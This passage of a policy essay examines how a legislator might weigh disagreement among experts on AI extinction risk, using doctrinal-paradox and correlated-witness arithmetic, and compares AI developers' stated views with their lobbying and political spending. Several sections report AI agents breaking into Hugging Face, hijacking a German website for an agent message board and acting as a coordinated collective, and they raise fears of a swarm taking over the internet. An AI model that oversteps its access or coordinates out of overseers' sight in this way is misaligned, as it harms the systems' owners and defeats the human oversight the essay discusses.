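| Successionist | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Dismisser | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Critic of the rule | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Majority | Yes, 2 to 1 | Yes, 2 to 1 | Yes, 2 to 1 | No, 3 to 0 |

Each premise has the support of two of the three advisers, yet all three oppose the rule. These advisers are simplified types, and real ones often reject more than one premise. Sutton, for example, has said he could accept humanity's end, and he also thinks central control of AI does harm.

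The legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager described this doctrinal paradox in *The One and the Many* (1993), on how courts with several judges reach decisions. In the standard example, a plaintiff wins only if there was a valid contract and the defendant broke it. The first judge accepts both claims. The second thinks the contract was valid but the defendant kept to it. The third thinks the defendant did what the contract forbade, but the contract was never valid. Two of the three judges find a valid contract and two find a breach, but the plaintiff loses by two votes to one because only one judge finds both.

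Christian List and Philip Pettit showed in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (2002) that no voting method can guarantee complete and consistent group judgements if it accepts any consistent set of individual opinions, gives every member equal weight and treats every proposition in the same way. A group has to give up at least one of these requirements, for instance by voting only on the premises and deriving the conclusion from them.

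The legislator can count her advisers' judgements of each premise instead of their verdicts, which changes a unanimous no into a yes. She doesn't need a vote on the first premise, that human extinction would be a loss, because she can answer that question of values herself. Suppose each adviser has a 70% chance of judging each of the two factual premises correctly, independently of the other judgements. If both premises are true, she would approve the rule 61% of the time by counting premises and 49% of the time by counting verdicts. If one is false, she would approve a needless rule 17% of the time by counting premises and 11% of the time by counting verdicts. Counting premises therefore suits a legislator who fears missing a necessary rule more than passing a needless one.

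### What agreement proves

Agreement strengthens a conclusion when people reach it for separate, sound reasons. If an engineer thinks a dam is unsafe because its concrete has cracked, and a geologist thinks so because the ground is moving, both can be right, and either reason is enough to evacuate the valley. Reasons that contradict one another can't all be sound, but they can still support the conclusion if one of them has to be right.

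Even advisers who give the same reason may not be separate witnesses. Suppose n people each estimate the risk, their errors are equally large on average, and the errors of any two of them have a correlation of ρ. A correlation of 0 means that one person's error tells you nothing about another's, and a correlation of 1 means that they all make the same error. Averaging their estimates is then as accurate as averaging those of a smaller number of fully independent people:

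effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Five witnesses correlated at 0.8 count as 5/4.2, or about 1.2, independent witnesses. Adding more hardly helps, because the effective number can never exceed 1/ρ, which here is 1.25. The right-hand column of the table applies the formula to the signatories of a July 2026 letter about slowing AI development, which 1,224 employees of AI companies had signed by the day after it appeared.

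| Correlation | 5 witnesses count as | 1,224 witnesses count as |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 5 | 1,224 |
| 0.1 | 3.6 | 9.9 |
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 2.0 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.25 |

Nobody has measured ρ for AI developers, and the formula is only a rough guide when people answer yes or no instead of giving a number. It still shows why a legislator should put more effort into finding one adviser from outside a circle than into hearing twenty more from inside it.

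The correlation can also differ from premise to premise. Common Dreams reports that Senator Bernie Sanders cites Geoffrey Hinton's estimate that AI has a 10–20% chance of wiping out humanity. Counting Sanders and Hinton separately on the size of the risk would therefore count Hinton twice. But Sanders's view on whether to accept such a risk is separate evidence, and arguably better evidence than Hinton's, since voters elected Sanders to make that kind of judgement.

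### Reasons for opposing rules

Sutton, LeCun and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz all object to strict rules for AI developers. Sutton compares central control of AI to restrictions on speech and thinks succession is coming anyway. LeCun thinks engineers can keep machines safe by giving them fixed objectives. Andreessen and Horowitz argued in *The Little Tech Agenda* (2024) that bad government policy had become the greatest threat to start-ups.

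The investors' reason is compatible with either of the others, but Sutton's and LeCun's conflict, because Sutton thinks machines will inevitably end up with the power and LeCun expects them to stay under control. If the legislator thinks there is a 60% chance that LeCun is right, she can't rely on Sutton's opposition for the other 40%. In the future Sutton expects, machines displace people, which she would count as a loss even if he would not.

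These allies would also disagree about the details of a bill. Exempting small companies would answer the investors' complaint but not LeCun's or Sutton's. LeCun accepts product standards, so limiting the bill to finished products should satisfy him on most points. Sutton might be the last to accept a bill, because he objects to central authority itself. The small-company exemption would also test whether the investors gave their real reason. Andreessen dismisses extinction risk as well, and if he still opposed a bill that exempted every start-up, the burden on start-ups could not have been his only objection.

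The opponents' views are also not independent of one another. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who blames calls for a slowdown on a "Doomer Industrial Complex", co-chairs President Trump's science and technology council, the Los Angeles Times reports. Jensen Huang took a call with Trump on stage at a conference and told him he agreed there had been too much alarm and that companies could pace themselves. If the views of the three men had a correlation of 0.5, they would count as 1.5 independent witnesses.

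### Reasons for slowing down

People who want to slow AI development differ among themselves at least as much as its defenders do. In October 2025, hundreds of public figures signed the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, which calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is scientific consensus on safety and strong public support. Semafor's *New petition calls for ban on AI “superintelligence”* (2025) lists Prince Harry, the rapper will.i.am and former Trump aide Steve Bannon among the signatories.

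*Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) collects some of the signatories' reasons. Stuart Russell wants "adequate safety measures" for a technology that its own developers think could cause extinction. Johnnie Moore, an evangelical leader, calls creating superintelligent machines unnecessary and "unacceptably dangerous and immoral". The actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt objects to AI that grooms children and makes "zillions of dollars serving ads".

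These signatories would disagree about whether scientific consensus on safety is enough. If scientists agreed that a particular system was safe, Russell would have what he asked for, but Moore would presumably still consider it immoral to build, and Gordon-Levitt would still object to the advertisements. The signatories also disagree about whether they called for a ban. Russell says the proposal is "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", while Max Tegmark, the institute's president, says that experts "want to ban it".

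Employees of AI companies published a letter, "Pacing the Frontier", on 28 July 2026. Nolan (2026) describes it in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* as a request for help building tools to slow AI down if that becomes necessary. Mowshowitz reports in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* that the signatories warned that progress could outrun people's ability "to understand or control the resulting systems" once AI automates AI research. They said that society may need "the option to buy time", and asked the US government to support an international effort to create that option. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter.

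Anthropic's staff supplied almost half of the early signatures. Mowshowitz quotes a count, based on LinkedIn staff numbers, in which 9.8% of Anthropic's employees had signed, compared with 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google's. The signatories had mostly read the same research, and all had just learned that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. Some also signed partly for the effect it would have. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, said he wanted to help establish "common knowledge" that coordination might be necessary. The letter is therefore much weaker evidence about the size of the risk than 1,224 independent opinions would be. It is better evidence that many insiders want a way to slow down, since that is what they signed.

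Their reasons vary widely. akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, saved a copy of the letter's website with 1,134 signatories, 70 of whom had left a public comment:

- Micah Carroll of OpenAI wrote that the world may soon want a coordinated slowdown or "an indefinite ban on AI development", whereas Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic doesn't think the current pace is dangerous yet.
- Schulman would like companies to start designing the tools voluntarily, before the government gets involved. Francesca Surraco of Anthropic wants binding regulation at once because she thinks voluntary commitments are not enough.
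- Dylan Moore of OpenAI wants the United States to keep its edge over competitors, while Michael Thiessen of Google wants to work with China.
- Danny Sawyer of Google fears that pacing could do more harm than good, and signed because a planned attempt would be better than a panicked one.

The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* also reports these disagreements. The letter's signatories include Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic six weeks later and called for a pause, and Dean Ball, who said he didn't know "whether or when" slowing down might be necessary. Daniel Faggella, who wants humanity to create a worthy successor, praised the letter as a middle way between international tyranny and releasing uncontrollable AI. He and Coxon could support the same tools for slowing AI until someone built a system that Faggella considered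 worthy.

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that opposes building superintelligence, complained that the wording hid these differences. He thought the public would take "emerging risks" to mean AI systems escaping from test environments, while many signatories meant machines replacing humanity. Mowshowitz agreed that the phrase was "maximally ambiguous on purpose", but defended it as necessary to get so many signatures. Both can be right, because the ambiguity helped the letter attract attention but also made each signature less informative.

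On 4 September, the lead sponsors of three state AI laws called on the leading developers to work together. Their statement, on the website of the New York State Assembly (2026), said that coordinated pacing was probably the only thing that could prevent a catastrophe. A few weeks earlier, employees had asked a government for help with slowing down. Both groups favoured coordination, but they had not agreed on who should organise it.

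### Amodei's essay and its supporters

Eight days later, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) gave two reasons for slowing down: AI had begun to speed up its own development, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face had behaved like a "fanatically devoted collective". He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the internet. He proposed that companies accept embedded evaluators, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and that democratic governments then seek agreements with authoritarian ones.

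He argued that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger if companies spent it on alignment, but he did not propose to stop training models. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* adds that he would not accept a slowdown that let China overtake the United States and its allies, and wants tighter export controls on advanced chips.

Altman replied the same day that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised to match the commitment on evaluators, according to Financial Express' *‘We must slow the pace’* (2026). In July, he had given a somewhat different reason for slowing down, saying that pacing might give society enough time to "harden around some of these new capability levels", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Altman's reason concerns the defences of banks, hospitals and other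 institutions, whereas Amodei's mainly concerns the models. They could therefore disagree over a clause on when a slowdown should end. If researchers solved alignment while hospitals still ran software that any criminal could break into with AI, the slowdown would have served Amodei's main purpose but not Altman's.

Musk posted that Amodei was "right" and that he had long been sounding the alarm himself. But they disagree about when a slowdown became worthwhile. The Indian Express' *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race* notes that Amodei did not join Musk in signing the 2023 pause letter. In his essay, Amodei says pausing made little sense then because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about alignment. A clause setting the level of capability at which a slowdown begins would expose that difference. Musk also made no commitment in his post, so it is weaker evidence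 of what he would support than Altman's promise is of what Altman would support.

Altman and Musk both answered Amodei in public within a day, so their agreement with him is not independent. Altman said OpenAI had been discussing the subject for weeks, which suggests he didn't simply follow Amodei, but both companies were reacting to the same attack on Hugging Face.

Sanders wants to go much further. Common Dreams reports that he and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September. It would prohibit superintelligent systems, pause advanced AI development until federal safety regulations are in place and create a cabinet-level agency. Sanders gives loss of control as one reason, but he also wants to stop "the greed of the Big Tech oligarchs" and halt data centre construction nationally. Proof that AI was safe would address only his concern about loss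 of control.

He and Amodei disagree about the clause on a pause. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He proposes a law with risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent AI from fully automating its own improvement, and pacing. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

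Some of Amodei's allies share his fear of extinction but not his estimate of how much time is needed. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, argues that making the risk very small will take many years of slowdown. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international deal, and would resume slowly only if China seemed determined to race. If Trump is right that America leads China by about a year, the United States could slow down alone for about that long without being overtaken. That would cover the lower end of Amodei's "year or two" but would be far too short for Lifland. In the earlier decision rule, they disagree about r, the share of the risk that an American law could remove by itself.

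### Studies of why people disagree

In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), the Forecasting Research Institute tried to find the source of such disagreements through an adversarial collaboration, in which 22 people with opposing views worked together to discover what divided them. The concerned participants, all experts on AI or related risks, gave a median chance of 20% that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The sceptics, mostly forecasters with excellent records on other subjects, gave a median of 0.12%.

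The participants looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and would bring the two groups closer together. One of the best was whether evaluators would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. They expected the answer to close only about one percentage point of the 20-point gap. Neither group moved much towards the other during the exercise. Their forecasts for the next thousand years were much closer, so much of their dispute was about timing. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned group 40%, that AI would cause extinction, a large fall in population or widespread misery in that period. The exercise took place before today's AI agents existed, and 22 people are too few to represent any profession, but it suggests that a single test result is unlikely to settle the argument.

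A larger survey points to a difference in how people picture AI. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, emailed 1,090 people with machine learning experience and got 111 replies. ("P(doom)" is the field's nickname for the probability of a catastrophe caused by AI.) Respondents rated their agreement with nine statements on a five-point scale, and their answers fell into two clusters. People in one cluster saw AI as a controllable tool, thought catastrophic risks were overstated and believed that anyone could switch off a misbehaving system. People in the other saw future AI as an agent that would be hard to control and would develop a drive to preserve itself.

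| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| Technical AI researchers should consider catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

Probably only seven safety researchers answered, since all of their averages are multiples of one-seventh. Field recruited most of them through a single fellowship, so their views are highly correlated. Their column is therefore weaker evidence than it looks.

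Field found that the least concerned respondents were also the least familiar with ideas from AI safety. Of all respondents, 63% had never heard of "instrumental convergence", the general idea behind Russell's coffee-fetching robot, or had only heard the name. Field concludes that better explanations of such ideas could help. That may be true, but people who already worry about AI are also more likely to read about its dangers. Familiarity also doesn't always produce worry. LeCun, for example, has debated instrumental convergence with Russell and still rejects it.

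The survey also contains a small example of agreement without shared reasons. About 77% of respondents agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that those risks are generally overstated. If both percentages cover the same people, at least 20% agreed with both statements. It would be accurate to report that three quarters of experts want researchers to be concerned, but that group would include many who think the risks are overstated.

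Even people who give the same probability may have different reasons for it. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) builds its estimates from four component probabilities and describes the values as rough guesses. Under the earlier split of p into k (the chance that someone builds a system capable of ending humanity) and h (the chance that it then does so), one adviser may put k at 50% and h at 20%, while another puts them at 12.5% and 80%. Both get 10%, and they may sign the same statement today. If someone builds such a system next year, the first will put the risk at 20% and the second at 80%.

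### When different reasons do no harm

A coalition can be worth having even when its members disagree about why they joined. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein defended such alliances in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (1995). One person may support a law protecting an endangered species because they value nature for its own sake, another because they want a stable ecosystem, and another because they hope the species will yield a medicine. They can pass it without settling which of them is right. Sunstein thinks this lets a divided society make decisions while its members keep their deepest commitments and respect one another's.

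Someone who fears extinction, someone who fears cyberattacks and someone who wants to curb large companies could all support the bill for testing before release. The GZERO Media columnist quoted earlier doubts that AI will end civilisation but supports global rules because he expects other crises. If different harms give people good reasons to support the same test, their disagreement about extinction is not an objection to it.

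This defence works best for specific rules. Sunstein also described the reverse case, in which people accept an abstract principle but disagree about what it requires, as people writing constitutions often do. "Pace the frontier" is an agreement of that kind. Its supporters share the phrase but haven't settled who would slow down, by how much, or until when. It can start a negotiation, but a regulator couldn't enforce it.

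The economist Bruce Yandle was more suspicious of coalitions in "Bootleggers and Baptists" (1983), which named the theory about Sunday alcohol sales. He argued that the moral campaigners supply the public justification while the people who profit watch the details closely. Bruce Ackerman and William Hassler described an expensive example in *Clean Coal/Dirty Air* (1981). In the late 1970s, environmentalists and eastern US producers of high-sulphur coal both supported strict rules for new power stations. The rules effectively required equipment to remove sulphur from the smoke, even where a station could have cut its pollution more cheaply by burning low-sulphur western coal. The environmentalists got a strict rule and the eastern producers kept their customers, but the public paid more than necessary for cleaner air.

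AI companies could have a similar interest in the details of a slowdown. GZERO Media suggests that they may welcome one because they are struggling to finance and build data centres fast enough. A company in that position might support a pause on training larger models while resisting limits on how quickly it sells its existing models. Its support might also end once its data centres were ready, even though someone who feared extinction could then have more reason to slow down.

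A coalition is most likely to fail in this way when events remove one member's reason but not another's. It can also fail before a law passes, if members who agreed on a general aim have to choose between clauses. For example, Huang prefers a single federal rule to a collection of state laws, while Mowshowitz reports in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei opposes broad preemption, in which a federal law overrides state AI laws. Both could tell a committee that they want Congress to act, but a clause cancelling state safety laws might win Huang's support and lose Amodei's.

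After a law passes, officials and courts have to apply it to cases that nobody foresaw, and they often look to its purpose for guidance. If some supporters wanted to prevent extinction and others wanted to protect jobs or keep ahead of China, that purpose may be unclear. The legislator can reduce this risk by writing into the bill what finding would start a slowdown, what would end it and who decides. She may lose some allies, but she would still have time to replace them or amend the bill.

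## Whether stated beliefs match lobbying and conduct

A company that calls for rules in an essay loses nothing if Congress ignores it. It commits itself more by taking a side on a bill that would bind it, and more still by spending money or canceling a product. If developers' views on extinction determined how they acted on regulation, those who warn of it would support safety bills that bind their own companies, and those who dismiss the risk would oppose them. The records of six developers only partly fit that pattern.

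| Developer | Leader's stated view | Position on bills | Political spending | One costly act |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | Altman signed the 2023 extinction statement | Opposed SB 1047, lobbied against SB 53, now supports SB 53 and several others | $25 million to Leading the Future from its president and his wife | Shelved GPT-6.1 Astra (fits the view) |
| Anthropic | Amodei puts the chance of a very bad outcome at 10–25% | Gave SB 1047 qualified support after amendments, supported SB 53 | $40 million to Public First Action | Withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release (fits) |
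| Google | Hassabis signed the statement, and Pichai has said humanity could lose control of AI | Opposed SB 1047 | A donation to President Trump's ballroom project | No clear example |
| Meta | Zuckerberg called takeover fears "more hysterical" than valid | Opposed SB 1047, wants federal law to override state AI laws | $65 million to four super PACs, which refunded $25 million | Gave away its Llama models (fits) |
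| xAI | Musk says AI "could kill us all" | Musk supported SB 1047 | More than $445 million from Musk, on many issues | Musk launched xAI within months of calling for a pause (conflicts) |
| Andreessen Horowitz | Andreessen calls the fear a category error | Opposed SB 1047, wants one national rule | $50 million to Leading the Future from the firm and its founders | The same $50 million (fits) |

Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, was speaking to CBS in 2023 when he made his remark about losing control, according to The Obsolete Newsletter. Andreessen Horowitz invests in companies that build frontier models, including OpenAI, but does not build any itself.

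Most of the costly acts could also be explained by self-interest. Meta paid to train the Llama models and then let anyone download them. Someone who thought such models could threaten humanity would hesitate to do that, but free models also hurt rivals that charge for theirs. In explaining its latest political donation, Anthropic (2026) said it had released Mythos Preview only to selected cyber defenders because the model had found thousands of serious software flaws. Anthropic gave up sales by doing so, but it also avoided blame for any attacks and gained a reputation for having a model too powerful to sell.

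### State bills from SB 1047 to SB 813

SB 1047, a California bill vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to write and follow safety plans for models that cost more than $100 million to train. Google, OpenAI and Meta campaigned against it. Leaders of two of those companies had signed the extinction statement the year before. OpenAI argued that such rules were a matter for Congress. Someone sincerely worried about extinction could believe this, since a federal law would cover more of the risk.

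Anthropic at first offered to support the bill only if legislators amended it. It objected to letting the state penalise developers before any harm had occurred, and to creating a new agency. After legislators accepted many of its changes, it told California's governor, Gavin Newsom, that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. So a company whose leader warns about AI's dangers helped to weaken a safety bill and then gave it lukewarm support. It may have thought the original version too rigid for a young technology, or it may have wanted less legal exposure. Musk publicly supported the bill, which would have applied both to xAI and to OpenAI, which he was suing.

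SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025, requires less. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) explains that the law makes AI companies with annual revenue of at least $500 million publish how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. They must report serious incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. Anthropic endorsed the bill before the legislature's final vote, but OpenAI lobbied against it. In a letter to Newsom that August, OpenAI (2025) warned of a "patchwork" of state rules and asked California to treat a developer as compliant if it had a safety agreement with a federal agency or had signed the EU's code of practice. Under that proposal, a voluntary agreement could have replaced a duty under state law.

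Meta's chief executive was the best-known head of a large AI developer to dismiss the risk of human extinction. The company called SB 53 a positive step after Newsom had signed it, when Meta could no longer stop the law and risked nothing by praising it. Endorsements made before a vote deserve more weight, because they can help pass a law the company will then have to obey.

### OpenAI's change of position

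In August 2026, a month after its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI asked California to strengthen the law it had lobbied against. It wanted the law to require companies to monitor models for dangerous behaviour during training and evaluation, and to meet stricter cybersecurity standards. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, published on 9 September, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer urged Congress to pass mandatory national requirements before it adjourned (Lehane, 2026). He said OpenAI supported SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315, which all concern the safety of the most advanced models. He also endorsed four more California bills, including SB 813, which sets up a system for approving independent safety assessors, and AB 1405, on AI auditors.

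Lehane admitted that OpenAI had not previously endorsed some of these bills and attributed the change to a recent jump in capabilities. NDTV's *In Shift, OpenAI Calls For US Regulations On Most Powerful AI Models* adds that the company had lobbied against some of them. All four had already passed the legislature when Lehane endorsed them. According to The Business Times' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*, Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405 that same day, so OpenAI's endorsement of those two probably made no difference. Its call for a federal law is more informative, because Congress had not yet passed one and OpenAI would have to obey it if it did.

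According to the same article, OpenAI's agents had hijacked a German website that spring and turned it into a message board for other agents, and company officials had known for weeks without disclosing it. Lehane was asking for a law on reporting incidents while his company had been slow to report one. The request and the delay are consistent if OpenAI wants a rule because it finds voluntary disclosure hard, but a legislator would be right to ask why it waited.

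SB 53 exempts companies with less than $500 million in revenue, and Lehane wants federal safety rules to cover only "the handful of well-resourced laboratories" at the frontier. A company seeking protection from start-ups would be unlikely to ask Congress to exempt them, which weakens critics' claim that the new position is an attempt to burden competitors. Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the stricter rules could create a regulatory "moat" around established companies if they eventually applied to smaller ones. OpenAI had warned in its 2025 letter that large firms can absorb compliance costs and young ones often can't.

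The proposal could still give OpenAI an advantage over other large companies. Suppose monitoring every training run costs $100 million a year, and OpenAI has already decided to pay this because of the Hugging Face attack. A law requiring everyone to do the same would add nothing to OpenAI's costs, but $100 million a year to those of a large rival that doesn't monitor its runs. OpenAI's support for the law would then not be a statement against interest, because it had already accepted the cost when it decided to monitor. OpenAI says its new safeguards have caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". Kimura acknowledged that the rules might both protect OpenAI and be necessary.

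### Federal preemption

The companies disagree most sharply over preemption. A single national rule is convenient for any company that sells in every state, so wanting one is weak evidence of what its leaders think about extinction. A warner's position should depend on what Congress puts in place of the state laws. Suppose that state laws together remove 5% of the risk, a strong federal law would remove 20% and a weak one 1%. With p at 10% and L at 1,000, as in the earlier example, the benefits are 5, 20 and 1. A warner should therefore accept preemption by the strong law and oppose preemption by the weak one.

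Anthropic's stated position is close to this. Reuters' *OpenAI president seeks AI safeguards as group he funds opposes curbs* (2026) describes Public First Action, the advocacy group Anthropic funds, as simply against preemption, and quotes Amodei calling it "too blunt". Axios' *Anthropic pours $20 million into AI policy fight* (2026) describes the group's priority more precisely as opposing preemption without a strong federal standard.

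OpenAI has moved towards the same view. In 2025 it wanted state rules to give way to federal agreements. Its *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (June 2026) proposed building a national framework on what the state laws have in common. Lehane now calls this "reverse federalism" and says that states should keep raising their standards until Congress acts. If Congress offered a weak law that cancelled the state ones, OpenAI would have to choose between the convenience of one rule and the standards it says it wants.

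A 269-page draft bill, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026, appeared at the same time as OpenAI's policy blueprint and started an argument about the bill's preemption clauses. In *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*, Zvi Mowshowitz refused to judge the draft before reading it. He recalled that people had made false claims about SB 1047, and about what others had said of it, with little or no consequence. Public comments on a bill are therefore often unreliable, even when the bill is specific.

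### The super PACs

Two networks of super PACs fought over these questions in the November 2026 elections. Super PACs are committees that may spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future, launched in August 2025, wants light national regulation that overrides state laws. Public First, launched some months later to oppose it, wants stronger safeguards. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reports the results, except for two of Leading the Future's races that were still uncalled.

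| | Leading the Future | Public First |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Congressional candidates backed | 48 | 17 |
| Elected | 41 (85%) | 10 (59%) |
| Average spending per candidate | $1.1 million | $3.7 million |

*AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) gives a lower total of $79 million for AI super PACs, probably because that figure covers only House and Senate seats.

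Leading the Future's higher success rate is poor evidence of influence, because it gave to many candidates who were almost certain to win. If it had backed 48 candidates who each had an 85% chance, about 41 would have been expected to win even if its money changed no votes. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) calculated shortly before the election that only 5% of the two networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. In one such race, super PACs linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on Darline Graham, the Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, and she lost.

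Most of the conflict took place in the primaries, and much of it was over Alex Bores, a New York legislator who helped write the RAISE Act and ran for Congress in Manhattan. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. He lost in June to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety, so his defeat did not gain Leading the Future an ally. Bores later told Sledge that the spending had drawn more attention to AI as an issue, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026).

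Two other legislators who wrote state AI laws, Scott Wiener (SB 1047 and SB 53) and Manny Rutinel of Colorado, won seats in Congress with Public First's help. UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost* reports that Public First transferred $3 million to a committee supporting Wiener. A third group, Guardrails Alliance, spent more than $1 million against two candidates for Congress, and both lost.

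Broader counts of the AI industry's election defeats also include the cryptocurrency industry's. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, found that the side the two industries backed had lost nine of the twelve competitive races called by the morning after the vote. But the crypto industry's main super PAC spent $166 million of the $250 million, so those losses mostly reflect crypto's spending.

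Winning candidates may also disappoint their backers. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, Florida's governor-elect, who then supported state AI rules that its donors oppose. Ben McAdams of Utah, one of its main beneficiaries, wants federal guardrails. By election day two thirds of voters thought AI would do society more harm than good, which probably worried candidates more than losing a donor. Leading the Future still has the easier task because, as its spokesman pointed out, regulation needs 60 votes in the Senate, so 41 senators can block it.

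### What the donations reveal about the donors

Leading the Future's main donors do not share a view of extinction. Andreessen dismisses the risk. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, gave $25 million with his wife Anna, although Altman signed the extinction statement. Brockman has written that being pro-AI "does not mean being anti-regulation", and OpenAI says the couple gave in a personal capacity. By the standard applied earlier to employees' opinions, the gift is not company policy, but a company's president has more influence over its lobbying than an engineer does.

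The Brockmans withdrew their promise of a second $25 million. NDTV Profit reports heavy pressure from OpenAI employees after Bores's defeat. In an internal message quoted in Common Dreams' *'Stand With the People'*, Brockman wrote that the super PAC "keeps reflecting on the company" and had become a distraction. He did not say he had changed his mind about regulation, so the withdrawal is better evidence of what OpenAI's staff would tolerate than of what he believes.

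Meta's committees also retreated, returning $25 million over the summer, according to The Daily Beast's *Zuckerberg’s $65M Political Power Play Takes A Turn*. A spokesperson called the refunds "adjustments". Zuckerberg may have been responding to how voters felt about data centres, and nobody has suggested that he had become more worried about extinction.

Anthropic gave Public First Action $20 million in February and another $20 million in July, on condition that the group not use the money to influence the election of any candidate. Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* reports that Anthropic had supplied half of the $80 million the group had raised. The condition matters less than it seems to, because Anthropic's gifts would have freed other donors' money for elections if the group had planned to spend $40 million on public education anyway.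 Amodei personally gave $1 million to the Public First network.

Anthropic's spending fits its leader's stated view better than Brockman's fits Altman's. It also suits Anthropic's business, because the company is known for caution and would prefer rules based on practices it already follows. Anthropic says governments should be able to verify companies' safety claims, fine those that break the rules, and slow or block the release of models that could cause a catastrophe. The last power could keep one of Anthropic's own models off the market, so the company's support for it is harder to explain as self-interest than its support for transparency.

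Both networks have made some of their money hard to trace. Bot Mutiny says Leading the Future routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, and a watchdog alleges that this broke disclosure rules. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) describes a nonprofit arm of the same network that can run advertisements without naming its donors, and says the side calling for tougher rules also has a transparency problem.

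Musk spent far more than both networks. Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, in *Dems made Big Tech a foil*, put his spending on Republicans in Texas alone at roughly $224 million. Most Republican candidates do not campaign on extinction risk. Musk may fear extinction but care more about other issues, or he may think no available candidate would reduce the risk. Either way, his warnings about extinction would not have helped anyone predict which candidates he would fund.

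### How companies influence policy without elections

Companies can also influence legislators outside elections. For their 2024 study of how AI companies "fine-tune" policy, Wei, Ezell and colleagues asked 17 policy experts what regulatory capture would look like in American AI policy, who was exerting influence, and how. They then counted the interviews in which each channel of influence came up.

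| Channel | Interviews (of 17) | What the company does |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Steers which problems and solutions officials consider |
| Advocacy | 13 | Argues for its position directly, for example through lobbyists |
| Academic capture | 10 | Funds or directs research that officials rely on |
| Information management | 9 | Controls what officials learn about its systems |
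| Cultural capture through status | 7 | Benefits from officials' deference to prestigious people |
| Media capture | 7 | Shapes what journalists report |

These numbers show how many experts mentioned each channel, not how often companies use it or how well it works. The interviews took place before the AI super PACs existed. Still, the ranking suggests that a legislator who studied only donations would miss a good deal. OpenAI's blueprint, good or not, is an attempt to set the agenda, and the company was managing information when it kept quiet about the German website.

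Donations can also help put a donor's concerns on lawmakers' agenda. Common Dreams repeats a finding by the news site The Lever that all five Democrats on a House commission on AI had received unusually large support from AI-linked committees, executives and investors. They include Ted Lieu, who signed the extinction statement in 2023, and Valerie Foushee, whom Public First supported in her primary. Donors may have changed these members' views, given to them because they already agreed, or wanted access to whoever would write the rules.

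Developers who warn about extinction and those who dismiss it can use all of these channels. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) lists company influence among the ways governments could lose the ability to restrain AI. He classes it as reversible, unlike the release of a catastrophically dangerous model, which he thinks is almost impossible to undo. This suggests that a later election could reverse the effects of a bad result, provided no one releases such a model first.

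### Training pauses and a withdrawn pledge

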